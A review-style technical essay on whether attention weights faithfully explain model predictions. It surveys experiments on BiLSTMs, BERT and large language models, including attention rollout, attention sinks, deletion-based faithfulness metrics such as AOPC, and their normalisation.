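Wen and colleagues tested three encoders (BiLSTM, CNN and MLP) with three attention functions (additive, scaled dot-product and a deeper network they call "deep"). They found that a BiLSTM with additive attention was the best of the nine combinations, which is surprising after so many poor results for BiLSTMs.

They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took the hidden state with the largest attention weight from each test text and estimated the mutual information between these states and the model's outputs. They repeated this for the second-largest weight, the third-largest and so on. They then tested whether the ranks with more attention also had higher mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts the top ranks more heavily.

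Average tau was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for deep attention and 0.45 for the dot product. Additive attention reached 0.92 with a BiLSTM and 0.88 with a CNN.

These results are compatible with the BiLSTM's failures because the test concerns hidden states rather than words. In "football is life", the large weight on "is" counts as a success because the hidden state at "is" contains the topic. The same weight would count as a failure if it were compared with a gradient or leave-one-out score for the word "is". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation would also have to connect the hidden states to the input.

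Tau also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If the three highest ranks have mutual information of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, tau is a perfect 1, yet shuffling the weights might hardly affect the output because all three hidden states are almost equally informative. And since each rank pools one hidden state from every text, tau describes the average pattern and may be high even if the order is wrong in many texts.

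Part of the agreement may also come from the model's design. The output depends on the weighted average, so a hidden state with most of the weight largely determines the output and must share information with it. The researchers ran two further experiments. When they froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly, so the layer can learn to find informative states that it did not help to create. When they fixed the attention and retrained the rest, tau fell by between 0.07 on SNLI and 1.70 on one bAbI task. They take this as evidence that the ranking is informative only if the attention layer is trained. However, they describe the attention values as "forced to a constant". If that means all the weights were equal, their ranking would be arbitrary and tau would fall whatever the encoder had learned.

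### Why the attention function matters

The dot product also did worse in the deletion tests. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention weight and found that, on average, they had to delete 60% of a text to change a decision with dot-product attention and 44% with additive attention. Jain and Wallace, however, had found the two functions broadly comparable.

Some of the gap may come from the models' starting values. When Tutek and Šnajder first trained dot-product attention with their software's defaults, the attention weights always became uniform, and altering them had no effect on F1. Drawing larger starting values for the query solved the problem. Wen and colleagues noticed that models with low tau tended to have nearly equal weights, so their dot-product models may have had a milder form of the same problem. If so, their result is due partly to starting values and only partly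 to the dot product itself.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out mathematically how training shapes dot-product attention. Their main model has no encoder, so each hidden state is just the word's embedding x. Every word then has an attention score s = x·q/κ and a polarity score e = θ·x, and both are the same in every text. Here q is the learned query, κ is the scaling factor (√m in the earlier formula) and the polarity score is the word's evidence. For small training steps, a word's attention score changes in proportion to

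(q·θ/κ) Σ yβα + (‖q‖²/κ²) Σ yβα(e − μ) + F

The sums run over every occurrence of the word in the training data. The label y is +1 or −1, α is the word's attention weight in that text, μ is the text's score, and β is close to 0 if the model already classifies the text correctly and confidently. The last term, F, is also divided by κ² and depends on how similar the word's embedding is to those of other words.

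The middle term contains α(e − μ), the gradient from the erasure tests. This term raises the attention score of any word that pushes texts towards their correct label, such as "fun" in positive reviews or "dull" in negative ones, but has little effect on the scores of neutral words. If this term and F dominate, attention favours words that matter for the classification, whichever class they support.

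The first term differs from the others in its effect because the sum Σ yβα is positive for "fun" and negative for "dull". Unless q·θ is close to zero, training therefore raises the attention score of one word and lowers that of the other. This term scales as 1/κ and the others as 1/κ², so it dominates when κ is large. A classifier can then give "dull" very little attention even though the word is strong evidence. If κ is too small, however, q·θ distorts the polarity scores. Sun and Lu therefore recommend an intermediate value of κ, or some way of controlling q·θ.

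The derivation assumes balanced data in which every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral, but it shows that attention maps can mislead even when word representations contain no context from other words. It also suggests another reason why predictions stay the same when the weights are changed. Once training has made positive words count as positive evidence, negative words as negative evidence and neutral words as almost none, most weighted averages of a clearly positive review will be positive. Bibal and colleagues likewise read the paper as explaining why predictions stay stable when attention weights differ.

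### What a practitioner can change

Of the possible changes, using fewer layers sacrifices the least F1. In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary experiments, BiLSTMs with one, two and three layers all had an F1 of 84.2 on SST, but the loss from shuffling the weights fell from 5.0 points to 1.2 and then 0.7. On IMDb, two extra layers raised F1 by 0.2 points and reduced the loss from 13.4 to 1.4. On 20 Newsgroups, a second layer raised F1 by 2.8 points, so using only one there lowers performance noticeably.

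An MLP encoder removes context mixing altogether. Judging by the accuracies Mohankumar and colleagues report, it scores 1.7 points lower than an LSTM on SST and 1.2 points lower on IMDb. The Diversity LSTM is no better than the MLP on SST and barely better on IMDb, so it makes sense to try the MLP first for sentiment. The MLP falls further behind the LSTM on Diabetes, by 6.9 points, and on questions about news stories, by almost 26.

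Where context matters that much, spreading out the hidden states or tying them to their words is a better option. Both need a penalty strength chosen for the dataset, and Tutek found that tying needs a weaker penalty for longer texts. Tying also requires the hidden states to be the same size as the embeddings. Training on masked words avoids an explicit constraint on distance, but it adds a second task and lowered F1 on Anemia by 2.7 points.

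Lin-TaSc adds only one parameter per vocabulary word and usually leaves F1 about the same, although BERT's F1 fell two points on SST with additive attention. The main drawback is that the explanation has to include gradients as well as attention weights.

Switching from dot-product to additive attention barely changed Tutek and Šnajder's F1 scores for ordinary BiLSTMs, so the main drawback is speed. Wen and colleagues also tried making the weights more uneven, using a variant of softmax that adds random noise and sharpens the result. Tau rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. But uneven weights are not necessarily more faithful. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and co-authors found that training for sparse attention generally reduced its agreement with other explanation methods.

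All these changes require retraining, so a hospital can't use them to find out why its current model flagged a patient last month.

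## Repeating the tests in transformers and language models

The small classifiers of 2019 had one attention layer, just before the output, so they gave only one set of weights to read. BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and in every head each token has its own weights over all the tokens. For a text of 20 tokens, that makes 144 × 20 × 20, or 57,600 weights. To get one number per word, researchers have to decide which of these weights to use and how to combine them.

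### Combining the layers

A BERT classifier places a special classification token in front of the text and bases its prediction on that token's vector after the last layer. The simplest map, called raw attention, shows how much the classification token attends to each word in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The eleven earlier layers have already mixed information between the words, so raw attention has the same weakness as attention over a BiLSTM. Averaging the heads is also questionable because they have different functions. Eggen and colleagues cite work showing that some of BERT's heads attend to words at a fixed distance and others to words in a particular grammatical relation.

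Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), traces attention back through all the layers to the original words. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector that came in, so a token keeps some of its earlier content whatever it attends to. Rollout assumes that the old content and the new count equally. If Aˡ contains the attention weights of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix (every token attending only to itself), then

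Âˡ = 0.5Aˡ + 0.5I

Rˡ = Âˡ Âˡ⁻¹ ⋯ Â¹

The map is the row of Rˡ for the classification token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a later vector, then adds the products.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good". In the first layer, "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives "good" 0.9 and "not" 0.1, so raw attention makes "good" look nine times as important. In rollout, "not" contributes 0.05 × 1 through a direct path and 0.45 × 0.4 through "good", for a total of 0.23. "Good" contributes 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27, and the classification token contributes the other 0.50. The scores for the two words are almost equal, which is reasonable because the vector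 for "good" already contained much of the information from "not".

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with the effects of blanking out words. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that they had compared rollout only with raw attention and had no benchmark independent of the BERT models. The missing comparisons are the more serious problem, since a test of faithfulness has to depend on the model. The paper proposed a method that combines relevance scores with gradients and gives a different map for each class. Rollout can't do this because it uses only attention weights, which are the same for every class.

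### Large weights on small vectors

Rollout also leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. A transformer head first transforms each token's vector into a value vector vᵢ, then outputs the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. Token i therefore contributes a vector of length αᵢ‖vᵢ‖. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. An attention map would colour the first token eight times as strongly, although its contribution is less than a sixth as large. Length is only a rough guide, because contributions can cancel out and later layers may make little use of them.

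Models often produce this combination of a large weight and a small vector. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. The unneeded weight can go to an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many positions, with little effect on the head's output.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* derives how small the sink's value vector must be for this to work. Suppose a set of tokens each give the sink at least 1 − ε of their weight, the head's output for them is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

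‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 2, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.21, about a tenth of V.

But some sinks collect information and pass it on to many other positions, and they look the same as idle sinks on an attention map. The paper found both kinds in a large image model. One group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while another had vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every position. Setting the value vectors of the idle sinks to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but removing what the other kind contributed did change them. The attention weights alone therefore can't show whether a heavily attended token matters.

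In language models, the first token is often an attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* measured how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention to a token 95 positions back was 87% lower than to one five positions back. But at 100 positions, it was 3.7 times as high as at five, because some of the measured tokens were the first in their text.

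In an attention map averaged across heads, sinks stand out even if they contribute nothing to the output, and heads that contribute little count as much as heads that contribute a lot.

### Deletion tests on five classifiers

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compared raw attention and rollout with other attribution methods on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2. For each text, they deleted the top 10% of tokens in each method's ranking, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used 2,000 test texts per dataset, except for SST-2, where they used all the test texts.

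The paper's own method, Contrast-CAT, compares a token's internal vectors with those from texts that the model confidently assigns to another class. It multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the average attention to the token, then adds up the results across layers. The table summarises the fall in probability over the whole range of deletions, and a higher score means a better ranking.

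| Model | SST-2, raw attention | SST-2, rollout | SST-2, Contrast-CAT | IMDb, raw attention | IMDb, rollout | IMDb, Contrast-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.386 | 0.329 | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.738 |
| DistilBERT | 0.363 | 0.322 | 0.685 | 0.172 | 0.231 | 0.752 |
| RoBERTa | 0.260 | 0.195 | 0.686 | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.738 |
| GPT-2 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.636 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.706 |
| Llama-2 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.620 |

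Rollout was no better than raw attention overall. With BERT, it did clearly worse on SST-2 and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, about the same on IMDb, and slightly better on AG News.

The identical scores for GPT-2 and Llama-2 are suspicious. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. If the researchers read the weights from the first position, where BERT has its classification token, both methods would give every other token a score of zero. That would explain most of the matching scores, but not the GPT-2 result on Amazon reviews, where the two methods differ. The figures for these two models are therefore weak evidence about attention.

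Most of Contrast-CAT's large lead comes from selecting maps with much the same test later used to evaluate them. The method makes up to 30 maps per text, runs a deletion test on each and keeps only those that do well. On BERT, its average score over four datasets was 0.556 before this selection and 0.696 after it, while the next-best method averaged 0.534. Including the attention weights had raised the score before selection from 0.506 to 0.556, so they contained some information that gradients and internal vectors did not.

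Another result suggests that attention can do much better when combined with gradients. On BERT, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave some of the lowest scores in the comparison, between 0.045 and 0.109 on the four review datasets. But deleting tokens from the bottom of this ranking gave scores between 0.660 and 0.709, about as high as deleting tokens from the top of Contrast-CAT's ranking. The attention-gradient ranking seems to be reversed, perhaps because the gradients had the wrong sign. If the order were corrected, this combination would roughly match the best method.

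Han and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks tokens differently for a different class. For raw attention and rollout, the correlation between the two rankings was essentially 1.00 on every model and dataset. This follows from how the two methods work, but it confirms that the problem with "dull" in the three-word classifier remains in transformers, since neither method can show which class a word supports.

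### Increasing attention in language models

Deleting words tests how an attention map ranks them. To test whether attention itself drives behaviour, researchers have to change it inside the model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, in every layer and head. The hypothesis was that these tokens relay information from earlier in the text, so more attention to them should help the model use its context.

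With the largest constant, 2, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B (24%). Each token gained less than 0.003 of the total attention. These increases are surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. In a single head, such a small rise would be expected only if these tokens already held roughly four fifths of the weight.

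The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3B got worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points, but only two runs support this result. The researchers checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't rule out that attention hardly shifted at longer distances. They also report the results as changes in "degradation", a word they use elsewhere for the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the experiment measures behaviour.

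A retrieval test is easier to interpret. The models were given four invented facts separated by filler text and had to choose the right name over three others. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA. The model whose attention fell more therefore also retrieved less, although the paper presents this result as the opposite of what the attention weights would lead one to expect. The change within each model is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Between 10 and 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0% while its attention fell steeply. However, this comparison isn't clean either, because the spacing between the facts also changed.

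The researchers conclude that function words matter through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they get. Their experiment with commas offers some support. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. However, the content words went into random positions, so the difference may come from position.

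### Learning how to read the weights

Instead of choosing a rule for combining heads, researchers can fit one to data. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this for language models that answer questions about a document. They wanted to know which parts of the document had influenced an answer. Averaging all the heads had worked well for some models and badly for others, so their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

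score of passage s = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention weight that head h in layer l gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.35 for A. If the coefficients are 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.18.

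To find the coefficients, the researchers removed a random half of the source text 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between that probability and the summed scores of the remaining text. They removed text by blocking all attention to it in every layer. This avoids a weakness of erasing weights in a BiLSTM classifier, where other hidden states may already contain information about the erased word.

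AT2 beat average attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen. It performed about as well as a method that repeatedly removes text for every new answer, even on Phi-3.5-Mini, where average attention did badly. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as one run of the language model.

On news summaries and three question-answering datasets, coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. They also worked for whole sentences, although training had used single tokens. But each language model needs its own set of coefficients, and fitting a set takes about 64,000 runs of the model.

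This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about what influences an answer. However, the weights alone are not importance scores, because the removals were needed to learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show one head that attends to the relevant numbers in a football report and others that attend to seemingly unrelated words. A person looking at a single head's map would not know which kind of head it came from. The coefficients predict the effects of removals, but they do not show that attention causes those effects, since a head could track important text and have little influence itself.

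*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) shows how much the information in attention weights can differ from their influence on a prediction. Mihaila trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people mark as reasons for a label. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, two from each of the 12 heads. One measures how much the classification token attends to that token, and the other measures attention in the opposite direction.

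ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on a third. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human annotators. The fourth row shows the best of twelve established methods for each task, so the method can differ between tasks.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
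| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on every task, so what it learned about attention carried over. Part of its advantage came from choosing how many words to highlight. Mihaila made each established method highlight 15 tokens on CoLA, where most sentences are shorter than that. The methods probably highlighted nearly everything, which would explain why random selection beat all twelve. On a measure that uses only how the words are ranked, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

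These scores measure plausibility, because the network learned from human marks and, for two of the tasks, from marks made by another language model. One of Mihaila's variants clearly shows the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. On HateXplain, using only the attention from each word to the classification token best predicted which words people considered important, with an F1 of 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet. But in BERT's last layer, those weights affect only the words' own final vectors, which the classifier never uses, so changing them could not change the prediction.

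### How many highly attended tokens a model needs

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured how useful attention's ranking of tokens is to a language model. In every head and layer, they kept only the N largest attention weights at each position and set the rest to zero. They looked for the smallest N that kept the model's prediction loss (which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the actual text) within 5% of normal. Keeping the top N tokens by attention harmed predictions far less than keeping N random tokens.

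The next table shows the required N for texts of 1,024 tokens. In the third column, the researchers ranked tokens by weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. In the last column, they ranked by weight and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. They tried this rescaling on only three of these models.

| Model | Ranked by weight | Ranked by weight × value length | Ranked by weight, rescaled |
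|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 227 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 60 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 31 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 16 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 | 11 | not tested |

Gemma-7B seems to need 226 tokens, but it needs only seven when the kept weights are rescaled to sum to one. Setting the other weights to zero removes those tokens' content, but it also shrinks the weighted average that forms the output. Suppose the kept tokens hold 60% of the weight and have an average value of 10, while the others average 9. The full output is 9.6. Setting the others' weights to zero gives an output of 6 without rescaling and 10 with it. Most of Gemma-7B's apparent need for more tokens therefore came from the shrinking average.

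Value lengths made a clear difference only for Llama-2-7B. This is consistent with the argument about small vectors, because a sink takes up only one of the N places, so leaving it out frees little room. Combining value lengths with rescaling raised the requirement above that for ranking by weight, from 7 to 11 for Gemma-7B, from 15 to 24 for Qwen and from 8 to 14 for Mistral. This is probably because ranking by contribution drops a sink with a tiny value vector, and rescaling then shifts its large weight to other tokens, so a head that was idle starts to affect the output.

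The ranking also becomes less useful in longer texts. The researchers asked questions that depended on one stated fact and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. Across four models, the fact's share of attention fell to an average of 44% of its original value, and about 50 times as many tokens ranked above it. Each background token was less likely to outrank the fact, but there were about 110 times as many of them. To preserve its answers, Llama-3-8B needed 32 tokens per head without added background and 316 with the most, while Qwen's requirement rose only from 32 to 64.

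These numbers do not identify the words a model used. Each head keeps a different set of tokens at each position, and Mudarisov and colleagues never observe the truly useful tokens that their theory assumes. A requirement of 16 means that 16 tokens per head are enough on average, not that the model relies on 16 words of the text.

### Attention now and usefulness later

Some systems save memory by permanently discarding the parts of an image that get little attention when a user asks the first question. This works only if attention during one question predicts which parts of the image will matter for later ones. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 conversations about images. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and measured how much worse the model's later answers became without each region.

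In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a region's attention during the first question had a weak negative correlation with its later usefulness (−0.103, 95% interval −0.147 to −0.048), though the result was inconclusive with a 2 × 2 grid. In Idefics3, a model from another family, the correlation was −0.263. For Qwen, keeping the quarter of regions with the most attention also did worse than keeping random regions, with a later prediction loss 0.053 higher. A better selection was possible, since choosing regions by their measured usefulness gave a loss 0.197 lower than random choice.

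Sinks may cause part of this failure. In 152 of the 200 conversations, Qwen's most attended region was the first one in the image. When the researchers flipped the images, the peak tended to stay in the same position instead of moving with the content. Removing the most attended regions also improved later answers. For Idefics3, removing the entire image improved later answers on average too, so its stronger negative correlation may partly reflect the images making its answers worse.

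This test is harder than the one Mudarisov and colleagues used. They recalculated the ranking for every new token, so each ranking only had to identify what the model needed for that token. In the conversations, attention to the first question had to predict the answers to later questions.

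## Why scores from two setups cannot be compared directly

In the deletion tests of Han and colleagues, raw attention scored about twice as high for BERT as for DistilBERT on IMDb reviews. To conclude that attention is twice as faithful in BERT, we would need to know what scores other rankings could get for each model, and how each model reacts to a review with words missing. Both can vary greatly between setups.

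### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many deletion scores are versions of two measures that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark with seven text datasets. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of p(x) for the full text x, and an explanation selects the words r. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the predicted probability should fall substantially when the important words are removed but change little when only those words are kept. If a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.60 without "waste" and "dull", and 0.85 for those two words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05.

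An attention map ranks the words but has no cut-off between important and unimportant ones. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. Other researchers remove one word at a time until none are left:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(x) − p(x without the top i words)]

N is the number of words, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", where the curve plots the model's probability as words are removed. For sufficiency, words are removed starting from the bottom of the ranking instead, and a low score is good.

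Papers use different conventions. For example, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can also rank two explanations differently by faithfulness.

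### The range of possible scores

The range of possible comprehensiveness scores can differ between models, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that attention ranks words better. Suppose attention scores 0.30 in model A and 0.40 in model B. If the best possible ranking scores 0.40 in A and 0.80 in B, and the worst scores zero in both, attention achieves 0.75 of what is possible in A but only 0.50 in B. If the worst ranking in A scored 0.20 instead of zero, attention would be halfway from worst to best in both models.

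Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use small invented models in *Normalized AOPC* to show why the range of possible scores varies between models. Two of these models add up evidence from four words. In one, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in that order lowers the output by 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. In the other, the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one word.

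Scores also depend on how a model combines words. If a model needs only one of two words, deleting one has no effect, but if it needs both, deleting one has the same effect as deleting both. Edin and colleagues built a model of each kind, with two pairs of words in each. The best possible score was 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. Film reviews often contain redundant praise, so even a perfect explanation can have low comprehensiveness.

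Hsia and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness also cannot exceed the model's original probability for the predicted class, which can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. The number of classes also affects how far that probability is likely to fall. If a model gives every class equal probability when the text is empty, removing all the text lowers a probability of 0.95 by 0.45 with two classes and by 0.85 with ten.

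Text length changes the range of possible AOPC scores even when the model relies on the same words. Suppose five words each contribute a fifth of the output and the rest contribute nothing. In a text of 10 words, the best ranking has an AOPC of 0.80 and the worst 0.30. In a text of 100 words, the best has 0.98 and the worst 0.03, because most of the steps in the average remove words that contribute nothing.

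A low score may also come from a model that has learned very little. In *ERASER*, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129 on film reviews and 0.010 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Random rankings scored 0.058 and 0.000 respectively, so attention did better than chance on the film reviews and barely better on BoolQ. But the film-review model had an F1 of 0.970, while the BoolQ model had 0.471, about as good as guessing, and the two models had different encoders.

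### Normalising the scores

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Their exact version tries every order in which the words could be removed, which is about 479 million orders for 12 words. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, so storing the results would reduce this to 4,096 runs of the model, but that number doubles with every extra word.

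For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² runs. With B = 5, BERT needed around a minute on one A100 graphics processor for a text of 100 words, and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. That beam was wide enough for every dataset except AG News, which needed B = 1,000. They suspect that some words in AG News affect the prediction only if several are removed together. A typical AG News text of 37 words requires about 1.4 million runs with the wider beam. Beam search can miss the best order, which makes the ceiling too low and the normalised scores somewhat too high.

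The limits on AOPC varied as much across real models as across the invented ones. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The next table shows how well the rankings before and after normalisation agree, measured by Kendall's tau. The researchers ranked models for a given explanation method, and explanation methods for a given model.

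| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. All methods share the same score limits for a given text and model, so rescaling can reorder them only when scores are averaged over texts with different limits. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared raw scores across models, and recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seed.

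Large differences remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that words act independently. The gap could also arise because the two models react differently to masked words, which normalisation does not correct.

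### What takes the place of a deleted word

A deletion score is meant to measure what happens when a model loses information. But, as Bastings and Filippova warned, a text with missing words may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, researchers replace it with BERT's mask token, leaving only the mask as input. The sentiment training included no lone masks, so the model's output for one depends largely on its starting values and other training choices. This more or less arbitrary output is then part of every importance score.

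Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, using ten seeds per model. They removed the same random words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with mask tokens lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Deleting the words from the text and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes were also worse in some cases.

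The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on what replaces the deleted input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 methods on an image classifier, and their order changed with the values used to replace deleted pixels. The paper proves that this happens even in a linear model. For example, if one input is 5 with a coefficient of 0.2 and another is 0.5 with a coefficient of 1, setting each to zero lowers the output by 1.0 and 0.5 respectively, so the first input looks more important. Adding the same small amount of noise to each changes the output five times as much through the second input. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input score best when inputs are set to zero, and methods that use the gradient alone score best when noise is added.

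Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information but leaves the input looking normal to the model. The existing replacements they tested achieved one at the expense of the other. Their experiments used images, but the choice of replacement also matters for text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced words in SST-2 sentences and tested the altered sentences on two versions of the language model Gemma-2b. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered sentences that were out-of-distribution, as a range over three methods of choosing which words to replace.

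| Replacement | Fine-tuned on SST-2 | General instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the words | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

By this measure, mask tokens were rarely unusual for the fine-tuned model but almost always unusual for the instruction-tuned one. A deletion score therefore tests different things in these two versions of the same model. The fine-tuned model's low figures may be partly due to the cut-off, which would be very lenient if fine-tuning had made some ordinary sentences score as unlikely too.

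In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own test, a second language model rewrites the words that an explanation method highlights in order to change the prediction, and the method scores well if few words have to change. Three different rewriting models ranked the explanation methods consistently, while the other replacements gave quite different rankings. Picard and colleagues warn that generated replacements can restore the information that researchers meant to remove. For example, if an image classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a model that fills in the deleted background will probably add snow.

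A classifier can give a high score to a completely masked input. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, tested classifiers that predict where proteins bind to DNA. For one protein, a fully masked sequence scored 0.596, above the decision threshold, while for another it scored 0.032. For the first protein, masking a quarter of the sequence in order of importance raised the average score from 0.676 to 0.767. Running a classifier once on a fully masked input is enough to detect such a high score.

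They also found that masking can change how a model splits its input into tokens. Masking 100 of 512 DNA letters increased one model's input from about 112 tokens to 253, while another model's input stayed at 513. Text models also differ in how they split words, so a fair comparison should remove the same words from each model's input rather than the same share of tokens.

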